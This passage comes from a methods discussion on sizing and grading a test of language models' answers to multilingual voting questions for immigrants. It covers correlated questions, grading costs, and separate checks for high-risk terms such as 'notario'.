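Similar questions add less information than unrelated ones. Asking "Can I vote by mail?" about ten states produces ten questions, but a model that misinterprets *papeleta* in the Ohio question will probably misinterpret it in the Texas one too. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of similar questions in each group and *r* is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, which raises the sample from 469 questions to about 891. Covering more topics in fewer states would require fewer questions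 for the same precision, but testers would learn less about differences between states.

Grading would be the main expense. A single run of 469 questions in five versions produces 2,345 answers per model. The 2026 election study collected 2,400 across six models, including answers to its questions about false claims. A group with less money could test two models instead of six and drop the fifth version, which is the least relevant to immigrants with little English. Like the election researchers, it could also have a language model flag possible errors for people to check, as long as people also review a random sample of the unflagged answers.

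A model can score well on a large test even if it consistently fails on a few terms where mistakes are dangerous. If five of 469 questions involve a *notario* and the model gets all five wrong, its score drops by only about one percentage point. But such errors can send immigrants to unlicensed advisers, so the model needs fixing whatever its overall score. Testers should therefore write a separate set of questions for terms like this, with many wordings of each question, and report the results for each term.
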